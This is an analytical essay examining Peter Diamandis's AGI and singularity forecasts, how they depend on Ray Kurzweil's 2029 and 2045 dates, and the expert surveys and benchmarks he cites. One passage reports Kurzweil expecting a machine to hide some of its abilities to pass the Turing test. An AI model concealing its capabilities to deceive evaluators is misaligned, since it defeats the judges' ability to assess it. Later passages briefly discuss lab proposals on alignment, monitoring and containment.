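# Peter Diamandis on when AGI will arrive, and his reliance on Ray Kurzweil's predictions

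## What did Ray Kurzweil predict, and how did Diamandis come to rely on him?

Peter Diamandis is an American entrepreneur. He founded XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions for technical feats such as private spaceflight, and co-founded Singularity University, which teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies. Through his books, his podcast *Moonshots* and his newsletter *Metatrends*, he has told the public for years that AI will match humans by 2029 and that a "singularity" will come by 2045. Both dates come from Ray Kurzweil, whom Diamandis calls his mentor. Kurzweil is an inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud and for synthesising music, and he now works at Google.

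Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across cognitive work generally. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far more capable than any human. "Singularity" is a looser term, which Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, traced through several earlier writers. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design their own successors. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used "singularity" for the runaway change that would follow once anything smarter than a human existed. Kurzweil adopted the word but emphasised the merging of humans with their machines.

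### The two dates

The 2029 date appeared in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) as a prediction about the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people. The machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil treats a pass as proof that an AI has mastered language and common sense. He has bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than the usual ones. He also expects that a machine will have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since instant answers to every maths problem would give it away. So even in his original prediction, a "human-level" machine meant one that far outdid people in most fields.

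Kurzweil's wording has varied, though, and so has the standard he sets for the AI. In 1999 he told The Christian Science Monitor, in *'Human' machines*, that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a person's brain and re-create its processes in a computer. His later short statements of the date, such as the one Futurism printed, mention only a valid Turing test. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he promised an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". In an October 2024 interview with Diamandis, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he said the AI would equal or beat the best person at everything, not just a typical person. More recently he has described AGI as having expertise in thousands of fields and combining it across them. No human has ever met that standard, and it is well above the general definition of AGI.

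This leaves room for people to agree on 2029 but disagree about whether it has already happened. Kurzweil told Diamandis in 2024 that people were already announcing that AI had passed the Turing test, and that it would take another four or five years before this was obvious. On *Moonshots* in 2026, he kept to 2029 for AGI. He thought AI still didn't understand physics and couldn't run a robot around a household, and he expected three years of premature announcements beginning that year.

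The second date, 2045, comes from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). By then, Kurzweil writes, people will have extended their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", and their intelligence will have grown millions of times over. He borrows the term "singularity" from physics as a metaphor for a change that nobody can see past with present-day intelligence. He does not think the rate of progress will become infinite.

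### From a price curve to 2029

Kurzweil's method begins with a graph of the computer that offered the most calculations per second per dollar each year, adjusted for inflation. He uses a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line continued through war and recession, and as hardware moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors, and then integrated circuits. He dislikes the label "Moore's law" because it concerns only the transistors on a chip. He told an audience at Diamandis's Abundance summit in 2023 that only ten of the 80 machines on his graph had anything to do with Intel.

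He explains the line by what he calls the law of accelerating returns: each generation of an information technology helps to build the next, so progress compounds. When one kind of hardware reaches its limit, another takes over. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, has the mathematics. Let V be the computing power that a given sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

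V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise over time and produces a "double exponential". The algebra is sound, but the assumptions already imply exponential growth, so the real evidence is the graph.

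The figures on the graph are mostly consistent. In his TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) started from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and ended with a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion, which he called a 75-quadrillion-fold gain. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 71 quadrillion, which is close enough given the rounding. The transcript of his 2024 conversation with Diamandis has 0.00007 for the starting figure, which would shrink the gain to about 7 quadrillion, so the TED figure must be the right one. A gain of 71 quadrillion is about 56 doublings, or one roughly every 18 months over the 85 years from 1939 to 2024.

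The recent pace is a little faster than this long-run average. Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he finished the 2024 book as when the 2005 book came out. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in some 18 years, or one every sixteen months, which is also the rate he states elsewhere in the book. This is slower than the pace he reported in his 2001 essay, where he wrote that the doubling time had fallen from three years in the early twentieth century to two years and then to one. Had it stayed at one year, the gain since 2005 would have been about 260,000-fold. By his own numbers, growth has remained exponential, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking, as double exponential growth would require.

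To get from the curve to a date, Kurzweil needed to know how much computation a brain performs. In the 2005 appendix, he estimated that reproducing what each region of the brain does would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Simulating every connection would take about 10¹⁹, based on 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10³ connections, and each connection handling 10² signals a second at 10³ calculations per signal. He used the lower figure, and the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines reached 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 around 2023.

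Kurzweil's forecast depended on software as well as hardware. He expected the software of intelligence to come from scanning and reverse-engineering the brain, a field whose tools he believed were doubling in power every year. Combining the two, he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. It notes that he never estimated how many years the software would take, so the few years between affordable hardware and 2029 are more of an allowance than a calculation.

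Half a trillion calculations per second for a dollar comes to 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. Before any correction for inflation, that is about a twentieth of what Kurzweil's 2005 curve required a year earlier. But Kurzweil had also cut his estimate of the brain's computation. In his 2024 book he puts it at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and by that measure $1,000 of computing matched the brain on time, since the best machine of 2023 delivered 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for that price. In the TED talk he remembered the 1999 requirement differently again, as "about a trillion calculations per second", without making clear whether he meant in total or per dollar.

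Kurzweil has long argued that such differences hardly matter because growth is exponential. In 2000 he said that a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would shift his forecast by only nine years, which assumes a doubling time of less than a year. With a doubling time of 18 months, the same error would shift it by fifteen years, and the hundredfold cut in the estimate from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ would bring the date forward by ten. Kurzweil has kept the date at 2029 despite that cut, which suggests that it is a judgement informed by the exponential curve more than a result calculated from it, though it may still turn out to be a good judgement.

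### Why the singularity waits until 2045

Sixteen years looks like a long wait if AI reaches human level in 2029 and keeps improving exponentially. Kurzweil's original reason for it was again a calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructed. He estimated that by the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to the combined capacity of ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each.

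Kurzweil did not count this as the singularity, because he thought it too small an expansion of human intelligence. He put the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the computing power produced in one year to be a billion times that of all human brains. AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be there, or why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough, and the arithmetic does not seem to explain either point.

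Diamandis has pressed Kurzweil on the same point more than once. In the October 2024 interview, he objected that AI was in some cases doubling in power every few months, and doubted that anyone could predict even 2035. Kurzweil replied that AI will do remarkable things in the 2030s that humans cannot, but that the singularity is something that happens to people. Today, he said, a person who looks something up on a phone waits several seconds and experiences the answer as coming from outside. He expects tiny robots in the brain to remove that gap during the 2030s, so that people cannot tell which of their thoughts are biological. By 2045, he expects the combined mind to have grown a millionfold.

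Diamandis also asked whether AI that improves its own design would cause a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to superintelligence. Kurzweil said no. He expected exponential growth, which becomes very fast but compounds steadily, and counted himself among those who expect a slow takeoff. The sixteen years therefore rest on two beliefs, that the important event is the merger and that progress will not jump ahead of the exponential curve, and someone who rejects either has no particular reason to keep 2045.

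Kurzweil's predictions of how much intelligence will expand have varied more than his date for the expansion. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him on a billionfold gain, in recent talks he says a millionfold, and in another *Moonshots* exchange, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he tells Diamandis that intelligence will become a thousand times greater. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, it will grow about 4,000-fold between 2029 and 2045, which by itself is more than enough for the thousandfold gain. A millionfold gain needs another factor of about 250 from better software or higher spending, and Kurzweil counts on software gains that multiply those in hardware.

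Diamandis sometimes cites Kurzweil's date for the singularity without using Kurzweil's definition. In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, Diamandis (2026) tells his newsletter's readers that Kurzweil's singularity is the point where AI "surpasses all human intelligence combined and begins recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems start to improve the design of AI systems. This definition, which doesn't mention joining brains to the cloud, is much closer to Good's and Vinge's definitions. It also makes it far easier to place the singularity well before 2045, as Diamandis has since done.

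### How the two men came to work together

In the 2024 interview, Diamandis recalled reading *The Singularity Is Near* while trekking in the mountains of Chile, before he had met Kurzweil. He already knew much of the material from his years at MIT, but it struck him that nowhere in the world offered an overview of all these technologies together. At the end of the book he wrote "International Singularity University".

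As Diamandis and Kurzweil remember it, Martine Rothblatt, founder of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, introduced them soon after a team won the first XPRIZE in 2004. Diamandis proposed the university over lunch, and Kurzweil agreed immediately. They founded it in 2008, with Kurzweil as chancellor and Diamandis as chairman, and launched it at the TED conference and at NASA's Ames research centre in California, where Google co-founder Larry Page came on stage to support the idea. Later they started Abundance360, a paid membership programme with an annual summit. Diamandis's first book, *Abundance*, grew out of a conversation with Kurzweil and Neil Jacobstein in the university's early days.

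Page, who sat on the XPRIZE board, also played a part in Kurzweil's move to Google. Around the time of his book *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil set up a company, Patterns Inc., and asked Diamandis to join its board. They hoped to raise about $50 million, and Diamandis arranged a meeting with Page. Page did not want to invest. He told them that Google had so much computing power and data that it made no sense to do the work anywhere else, and he offered to buy the company, which was then two weeks old. Diamandis likes to say that he got Kurzweil "his first job".

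The two have also endorsed each other's books. On the cover of *The Singularity is Nearer*, Diamandis calls Kurzweil "the greatest oracle of our digital age" and praises his projections of "what is likely to happen and when". In the 2026 newsletter, Diamandis offered readers a place at a five-hour private session with Kurzweil at MIT if they bought 100 copies of *We Are As Gods*, his new book with Steven Kotler. In making the offer, he cited Kurzweil's record, including the 86 percent accuracy that Kurzweil calculated for himself, and Kurzweil's forecast of AGI within three years, and wrote, "I believe him."

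There is no reason to doubt that Diamandis does; he says the book impressed him before he knew Kurzweil. But he is vouching for a friend of twenty years with whom he has built two organisations, and whose forecasts help to sell his books and events. His confidence in the 2029 date therefore adds very little independent evidence for Kurzweil's prediction.

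## When has Diamandis said AGI will arrive, and how have his dates moved since ChatGPT?

Diamandis has pointed to 2029 as the year for AGI since at least 2015. Neither ChatGPT's release in November 2022 nor the much stronger models of 2026 changed that date. But he has changed his idea of what should count as AGI, and also how he uses the word "singularity". In early 2026 he used it for an event due by 2045, and by July he used it for something already under way.

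### The year that stays put

In *Bold*, the 2015 book he wrote with Steven Kotler, Diamandis repeated Kurzweil's prediction that in 2029 AIs would "do everything better than humans" (quoted on Quotewise). That is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as the term is generally used. Diamandis gave no date of his own, but he said Kurzweil's predictions had "an amazing track record for accuracy".

In a blog post of 28 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT, Diamandis treated AGI and ASI as the same thing, wrote that AI had passed the Turing test, and repeated the 2029 date. These claims fit together oddly, because Kurzweil had originally predicted that AI would pass the Turing test in 2029. If it had already passed, the forecast had come true at least five years early. Diamandis neither said so nor brought the date forward, but kept 2029 as the date for something harder. Kurzweil avoided this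 problem because he did not accept that AI had passed the test.

When he interviewed Kurzweil in October 2024, Diamandis questioned the wait until 2045 but did not propose a different date for AGI. In February 2025, Mo Gawdat, once the chief business officer of Google X, argued as a guest on *Moonshots* that AGI had effectively arrived, according to Ray Data Co's *AGI Is Here You Just Don’t Realize It Yet* (2025), which shares its title with the episode. Gawdat pointed to the scores of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and to AI capability doubling about every six months. Salim Ismail, a regular co-host, was more cautious. He expected society to take ten years to change because people are slow to adopt new capabilities, as they have been with self-driving cars.

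Diamandis stated his own position most clearly in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. He must have written it between early February 2026, when the newest models he mentions came out, and 9 March, when a summit he advertises in it was due to begin. "We have three years left," he told his readers, and anyone who had recently used GPT-5.3, Claude 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro would know that "we're on track". His questions for his coming event with Kurzweil included what the world would look like "when AGI arrives in 2029" and how AI would get from AGI to ASI. So he used AGI to mean "human-level AI", with superintelligence as a later stage.

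That target is easier to meet than the one in *Bold*, and much easier than the one from December 2023, which merged AGI and ASI. He may have made it easier on purpose, but loose wording seems more likely, because later in 2026 he again said "AGI ASI" as though it were one term.

Through the rest of the year, he used Kurzweil's date mainly as a benchmark for other people's views. On 1 June, in *TRACKING THE SINGULARITY*, he described Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as "aligning his AGI timeline with Ray Kurzweil". On 30 November, in *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, Diamandis (2026) reported that even the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in a conversation with Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had said the 2029 forecast now looked "so conservative". Diamandis obviously approved of the remark and presented it as a sign of how far AI had outrun expert predictions.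 Quoting Harari here is the closest he comes to moving the date himself.

### Who said that it was already here?

Diamandis's own words on AGI are more careful than the titles or summaries of several 2026 interviews and podcast episodes, which state that AGI or the singularity has arrived. On the *Moonshots* episode of 9 January, transcribed in StationLM's *The 2026 Timeline* (2026), he asked "What the heck is AGI anyway?" and wondered whether it might have arrived already. He mentioned Elon Musk's view that it would come that year, and another estimate of five or six years, without choosing between them. He did call 2026 the "year of the singularity", but he presented this as the main message of his recent conversations with Musk and of Musk's posts.

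The claim that general intelligence arrived years ago comes from Diamandis's co-host Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist, who dates it to 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. When Diamandis brought this up in January, Wissner-Gross confirmed that he had argued general intelligence "arrived long ago". He was warier of the term AGI. He said that asking whether AGI had arrived was a trick question because everyone had their own definition, and that he preferred to argue about benchmarks. Dave Blundin, an investor and the third regular co-host, agreed, and thought that anyone who spent much time on the definition had already missed the opportunity.

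Wissner-Gross's date came up again on the episode of 19 July. When Diamandis joked about the trouble with defining AGI, somebody answered, "Six years ago, Peter." The transcript in *Urgent Update- AI Sputnik Moment* (2026) attributes the line to the guest, Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque, but the speaker was probably Wissner-Gross. The transcript's speaker labels are unreliable, since a passage under Alex Wissner-Gross's name describes work that "Alex and I" have done.

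The same date appears in a summary that seems to get Diamandis wrong. TeamDay's *Diamandis* says he opened episode 228, from early February 2026, by claiming that we had passed the singularity around 2020. It quotes other lines from the episode but none for this claim, and it uses "Diamandis" and "the panel" interchangeably. Video Highlight's notes, *The Frontier Labs War*, include a similar remark, that the real change was people's willingness to admit how far AI had come, but don't identify the speaker. In Video Highlight's notes on the previous episode, *OpenClaw Debate*, an unnamed speaker declares that AGI has officially arrived.

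The 2020 date makes Wissner-Gross the most likely source of the claim in episode 228. It also conflicts with what Diamandis wrote at most a few weeks later, when he told newsletter readers to expect the singularity by 2045, which he said was nineteen years away.

Diamandis gave the podcaster Tom Bilyeu a 2026 interview titled "AGI Is Here". In Summify's machine-written summary, *AGI Is Here*, Diamandis asserts that AGI has arrived, but the summary contains no quote of him saying so, and the software could have taken the claim from the title. Unless a recording shows otherwise, the phrase is best treated as the headline on Bilyeu's video.

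Another 2026 interview, with the physicist Brian Keating, provides better evidence because Castmagic's *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating* gives Diamandis's words at length. Keating argued that AGI had not arrived. He proposed testing for it by training a model only on physics from before 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at Einstein's insight that a person in free fall feels no gravity. He and a student had tried something like this, and their models had failed.

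Diamandis replied by citing Hassabis's estimate of a 50 percent chance that the field could reach "whatever the fuzzy definition of AGI is" without another breakthrough. He didn't say that AGI was already here, and his answer suggests he didn't think it was.

He has been much bolder about the singularity. He opened the July episode, a special about Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by promising listeners a front-row seat to "the coming singularity". He then corrected himself to "the present singularity", and finally to "the continuous singularity". In a post that month, he told readers that we are in the singularity. The show had already titled an October 2025 episode "The Singularity Is Here", according to Metacast's listing.

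That July, the head of OpenAI expressed the same opinion as Diamandis, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. An expert objected that the evidence, a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face involving OpenAI, did not prove that the singularity had arrived.

### How "2029" fits with "already here"

Less than ten minutes after saying the singularity had already arrived, Diamandis asked his guests whether the field needed another breakthrough "to get to AGI". Kurzweil's timetable puts AGI first, in 2029, and the singularity in 2045. Diamandis used the same order in the early-2026 newsletter, so the singularity can have arrived before AGI only if he now means something different by the word.

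That could happen because the newsletter's own definition has two parts: AI surpasses all human intelligence combined, and AI begins to improve itself. Many people in the industry would say that the second has started. StationLM's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a summary of the *Moonshots* episode of 19 February, draws this conclusion because frontier labs use their own models to develop better ones, and it therefore describes the singularity as "not a future event but an ongoing process". Somebody on episode 228 also proposed recursive improvement as the definition. Diamandis has said both that the singularity is here, which can be argued if the test is self-improvement, and that it will come in 2045, which can still be argued if AI must exceed all of humanity.

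Neither test would be enough for Kurzweil, who defines the singularity as the merger of people with their machines. An AI could improve itself, or outthink everyone on Earth, and still leave human minds as they are.

The move from "by 2045" to "present" is mostly a change in how Diamandis defines the Singularity, because he doesn't say in any of these statements that AI has already surpassed all of humanity combined, or that it will do so sooner than he used to think. By November he was writing of guiding ourselves "through the Singularity toward a future of abundance", as if it were a period that would end. Such a period could begin before AGI and continue long after it.

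The newsletter places the start of recursive self-improvement after AGI, within a singularity due by 2045. Yet in episode 228, recorded at about the time the newest models in that newsletter came out, the hosts were already describing Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as capable of it. If they were right, half of the 2045 prediction had come true almost two decades early, but Diamandis doesn't mention this in the newsletter.

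His use of "superintelligence" is just as loose. He told Keating that he would once have guessed that "this level of super intelligence," meaning today's chatbots, would cost a million dollars a month or more, when in fact people can use it for free. Elsewhere in the same conversation, he used "AGI ASI" for a future system that would simulate a hundred billion scenarios and pick the best one.

Diamandis knows that the terms are poorly defined. When Mostaque said in July that the answer depended on how one defined AGI, he replied, "Don't get me started," and in January he had suggested inventing better metrics. He has also said that machine consciousness will arrive in "a blurred moment in time", just as the Turing test and AGI do. That view is reasonable, but it makes his 2029 forecast hard to check. If nobody can say when AI becomes AGI, a supporter can choose whichever definition makes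 the forecast look better. Kurzweil at least accepts that some claims that AGI has arrived will be premature.

### Five years, and then eighteen months

Two of Diamandis's 2026 forecasts set deadlines for something other than AGI. He told Keating that "within five years we are going to crush all these limitations", meaning the limits on what AI can do in science. He expected mathematics to be solved first, followed by physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. *Solve Everything*, a paper he wrote with Wissner-Gross, describes the method, which is to set a benchmark for each field, build the software that lets AI models work on it, and repeat quickly. He called this "our belief" and said it was not provable.

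Five years from the interview is 2031, about two years after Kurzweil's date for AGI. The two dates are compatible, but Diamandis seems to expect most of the scientific benefits almost immediately after AGI, while Kurzweil expects steadier progress. This is a larger difference from his mentor than anything Diamandis has said about 2029.

The other deadline comes from the 30 November newsletter, where Diamandis wrote that "the next 18 months will likely define the decade and the century ahead." That period ends in late May 2028. He was referring to choices by AI companies and governments about alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want) and containment, and he did not predict that AGI would arrive in that time. StationLM's *The AI CEO Arrives* quotes a speaker making a similar claim in February, on episode 230 of *Moonshots*, that "the next 18 months to two years" would set the rules.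 That period would end between August 2027 and February 2028, so the end date had moved later within nine months.

Diamandis had more or less predicted this in January. When Ismail said that 2026 would be among the most important years in centuries, Diamandis answered that every year would be. Wissner-Gross explained that every point on an exponential curve looks like the bend, because the curve has the same shape everywhere. Anyone who believes in Kurzweil's curve should therefore always expect the next 18 months to feel decisive, and that feeling is weak evidence of how close AGI is.

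The November newsletter is more specific about what people should do. Harari had called AI "a problem of pace", and Diamandis agreed. He wants the labs to "pace progress deliberately rather than slam on the brakes", and he backs two proposals. The first is a shared speedometer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just published the company's internal measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested that every lab track it. The labs would agree on limits and promise not to cross them until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. The second is Musk's idea of shared brakes, in which rival labs run their own safety tests on each frontier model before its release.

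Diamandis also asks every lab to publish quarterly the share of its computing power it uses for alignment. He puts alignment ahead of control because he accepts that Harari may be right to doubt that humans can control a superintelligence over the long run.

These proposals also affect how to read the 2029 date. Kurzweil's forecast assumes that progress will keep to its curve, but if labs agreed on a limit and stayed within it for long enough, AGI would come later. By calling for such a limit, Diamandis accepts that the date depends partly on what a handful of companies choose to do.

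## What evidence does Diamandis give, and what does it show?

Diamandis supports Kurzweil's date of 2029 with other people's forecasts and news of what AI can do, rather than a calculation of his own. The forecasts show that many informed people now take a date near 2029 seriously, though fewer agree with it than he suggests. The news is better evidence, especially the news about mathematics, but some of the numbers he picks have little to do with how close AGI is.

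### Have the experts come round?

Diamandis starts his account of expert opinion with a Stanford conference around 2000, where AI experts supposedly thought human-level AI was a century away. He then says the date predicted on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2042 in 2021 and 2030 in 2022.

The Stanford poll comes from Kurzweil, whose accounts of it vary. In a March 2025 talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that several hundred AI experts came and about 80 percent agreed AGI would arrive, but in a hundred years. He said he alone expected it by 2029. In an earlier panel discussion, recorded in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, he gave the consensus as "hundreds of years, if ever", with a quarter of the experts answering "never".

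He probably means a symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Stanford in April 2000. Kevin Kelly, who took part, recalls it in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*. An eyewitness report of the same name, from The Integrity Papers (2000), puts the crowd at 700 to 800 and mentions no poll. Hofstadter admitted to stacking the panel with people sympathetic to the idea of sentient systems. One of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, talked as if everything promised of robots would arrive soon, so Kurzweil can hardly have been the only optimist there. The eyewitness had driven 250 miles to attend and seems to have been an interested outsider. Somebody may well have asked for a show of hands, but it would have polled whoever happened to attend.

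Kurzweil also cites a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, where he says the consensus had come down to 50 years. The figures in AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* don't support that. Asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent "never". Many of the respondents were probably students.

Anyone can join Metaculus and make forecasts, so it isn't a survey of experts either, though the site scores people on their accuracy. Metaculus has two questions about AGI, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explained in 2023. The weaker one requires a single system that can, among other things, do the maths section of the SAT from images and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger one adds a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner and robotic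 skills such as assembling a car from instructions.

Diamandis's 2042 is the forecast for the weaker question. About a year before The Decoder's article, the forecast for the stronger question was 2057. When the article appeared, the stronger question's forecast was October 2031 and the weaker question's had fallen to January 2026. If his 2030 figure came from the stronger question, he was comparing forecasts for two different definitions of AGI. Still, both forecasts fell by more than 15 years in about a year.

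He leaves out that the stronger forecast has hardly moved since 2023. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' question page, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), was April 2030. A year later it was back to 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus median was November 2030, only eleven months earlier than in 2023. FutureSearch (2026) found a similar reversal among well-known forecasters. Most moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

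Professional researchers have mostly given later dates than Metaculus:

| Forecasters | What had to arrive | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people | 2060 | AI Impacts |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 | AI Impacts |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
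| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users, late 2026 | The weaker test | September 2027 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus users, late 2026 | The stronger test | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The spring 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The panel members predicted when most of them would agree that a commercial system existed that could beat 90 percent of the professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a 25 percent chance of happening by 2039.

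Diamandis puts the 2022 forecast at 2030, but the median AI researcher that year said 2060. Researchers have underestimated the pace of AI progress before, though. As 80,000 Hours points out, in 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The 2026 panel may be making the same mistake. Its median forecast was that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

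The newest Metaculus figures put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 between 25 and 50 percent, using a definition that includes robotics. Those odds make Kurzweil's date a respectable forecast, which most people didn't think it was in 2000, but they don't make it the consensus.

### Musk and Hassabis

Diamandis also relies on prominent people who agree with him, above all Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Musk's dates are weak evidence because he keeps changing them. In 2020 he expected AI to overtake people by 2025. In January 2026 he expected AGI that year, and in July, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, he wrote, "We are in the Singularity." Someone who keeps predicting that AGI is near will eventually be right, but Musk's latest prediction gives us little reason to think it is near now.

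Musk's economic forecasts are bolder still. Diamandis told Keating that Musk expected double-digit GDP growth within two years and triple-digit growth by 2030. A small group of 35 forecasters on Metaculus expects the world economy to be growing by about 7 percent a year five years after AGI arrives, less than a tenth of Musk's figure for 2030.

Hassabis is more careful, and Diamandis overstated what he said. In *TRACKING THE SINGULARITY*, Diamandis wrote that Hassabis had tightened his timeline to 2029, and linked to an Axios interview. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility. Blizine (2026) reported that he said "around 2030, plus or minus a year" on stage that week. Diamandis also put quotation marks around a warning that society has only a few years to prepare, but the wording is the Axios reporter's paraphrase.

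The difference is only a year, and Hassabis seems to have moved towards Kurzweil. In an earlier interview covered by heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said AGI was five to ten years away at the earliest. But a range centred on 2030 includes as many years after 2030 as before it, and Diamandis reported only the early end.

Hassabis also proposed testing for AGI by training a model on physics up to 1901 and seeing whether it can derive special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. Diamandis told his readers about the test and added that current systems can't pass it, which is to his credit because it counts against the idea that AGI is already here. But the test is hard to run. Keating, who had tried a similar test for general relativity, told Diamandis that an ordinary model has already absorbed traces of Einstein's ideas, even from Spider-Man films. A fair attempt would need a capable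 model trained only on old texts.

Agreement among three company leaders is much weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the leaders study the same benchmark results and talk to each other. They see new models before anyone else, and 80,000 Hours says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But they also raise money on the promise of AGI, and Hassabis told Axios that some of his language was deliberately "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare.

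Diamandis belongs to the same circle. He has interviewed Musk twice in recent months, and Keating introduced him as someone who had funded AI labs. When he cites Musk and Hassabis to support Kurzweil, and Kurzweil to support his own optimism, he counts much of the same confidence more than once.

### Test scores and release dates

In 2023 Diamandis could point to the exams that GPT-4 had passed. By June 2026 he was quoting the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with 61.4 points, 1.2 more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, Opus led by 69.2 to 58.6. He also told Keating that AI systems now had IQs from the mid-130s to 140.

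These are real gains, but exams and IQ tests work for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly follow a conversation and remember yesterday's instructions, so examiners don't need to test for those. AI's abilities are more uneven. *Hurtling through 2026*, a 2026 review of ten predictions about AI, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the children's game *Pokémon Red* for the first time only in May, after about 112,000 steps.

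Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Wissner-Gross said on Diamandis's own podcast that the leading models score within a narrow band for this reason, and he wanted new tests built from unsolved problems in science and engineering. Metaculus forecasters expect the best score on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the puzzle test that Gawdat cited, to reach 96.5 percent before 2027, but users of the same site don't expect general AI until late 2030. They evidently don't think that solving the puzzles is enough to count as general AI.

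Diamandis gives even more weight to the speed of releases. Opus 4.8 came six weeks after Opus 4.7, and he saw the shrinking gaps between announcements as the week's main pattern. Wissner-Gross predicted that monthly updates would become weekly, then daily, then hourly.

But the number of releases depends on how many companies are competing and how they divide their work into releases. A company that improves its models by 12 points a year on some index can release one model with a 12-point gain or twelve models with one-point gains. The second schedule looks much faster, but the progress is the same. Even four frontier releases in one week might together add little to what the best model could already do. The important measure is improvement per year. METR's time horizons are better evidence of it because they don't depend on how many models come out, though they cover only software tasks.

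### Tenfold, then a hundredfold?

Diamandis's claim about computing power comes closest to Kurzweil's own method. Diamandis and Kotler (2026), in *We Are as Gods*, write that computing power grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2022 and is now "surging toward one-hundred-fold gains". They don't say whether they mean the power of a chip, the computing a dollar buys, or the computing used to train one model. They also define their baseline, Moore's law, inconsistently, as a doubling every eighteen months on one page and a "yearly doubling" on the next.

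Which quantity they mean matters a great deal. On Kurzweil's figures, the computing that a dollar buys grows by roughly 70 percent a year. The computing used to train the largest models has grown much faster because companies also spend more, and this is probably the quantity the book refers to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, estimated in 2024 that training computing had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Over a decade, that rate multiplies computing by between one million and ten million, whereas the book's tenfold annual growth multiplies it by ten billion, at least a thousand times as much.

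A hundredfold rise every year looks impossible to sustain. If a dollar buys 1.7 times as much computing each year, spending would have to grow about sixtyfold a year to supply the rest. A $100 million training run would be followed by one costing $6 billion, and then by one costing $360 billion.

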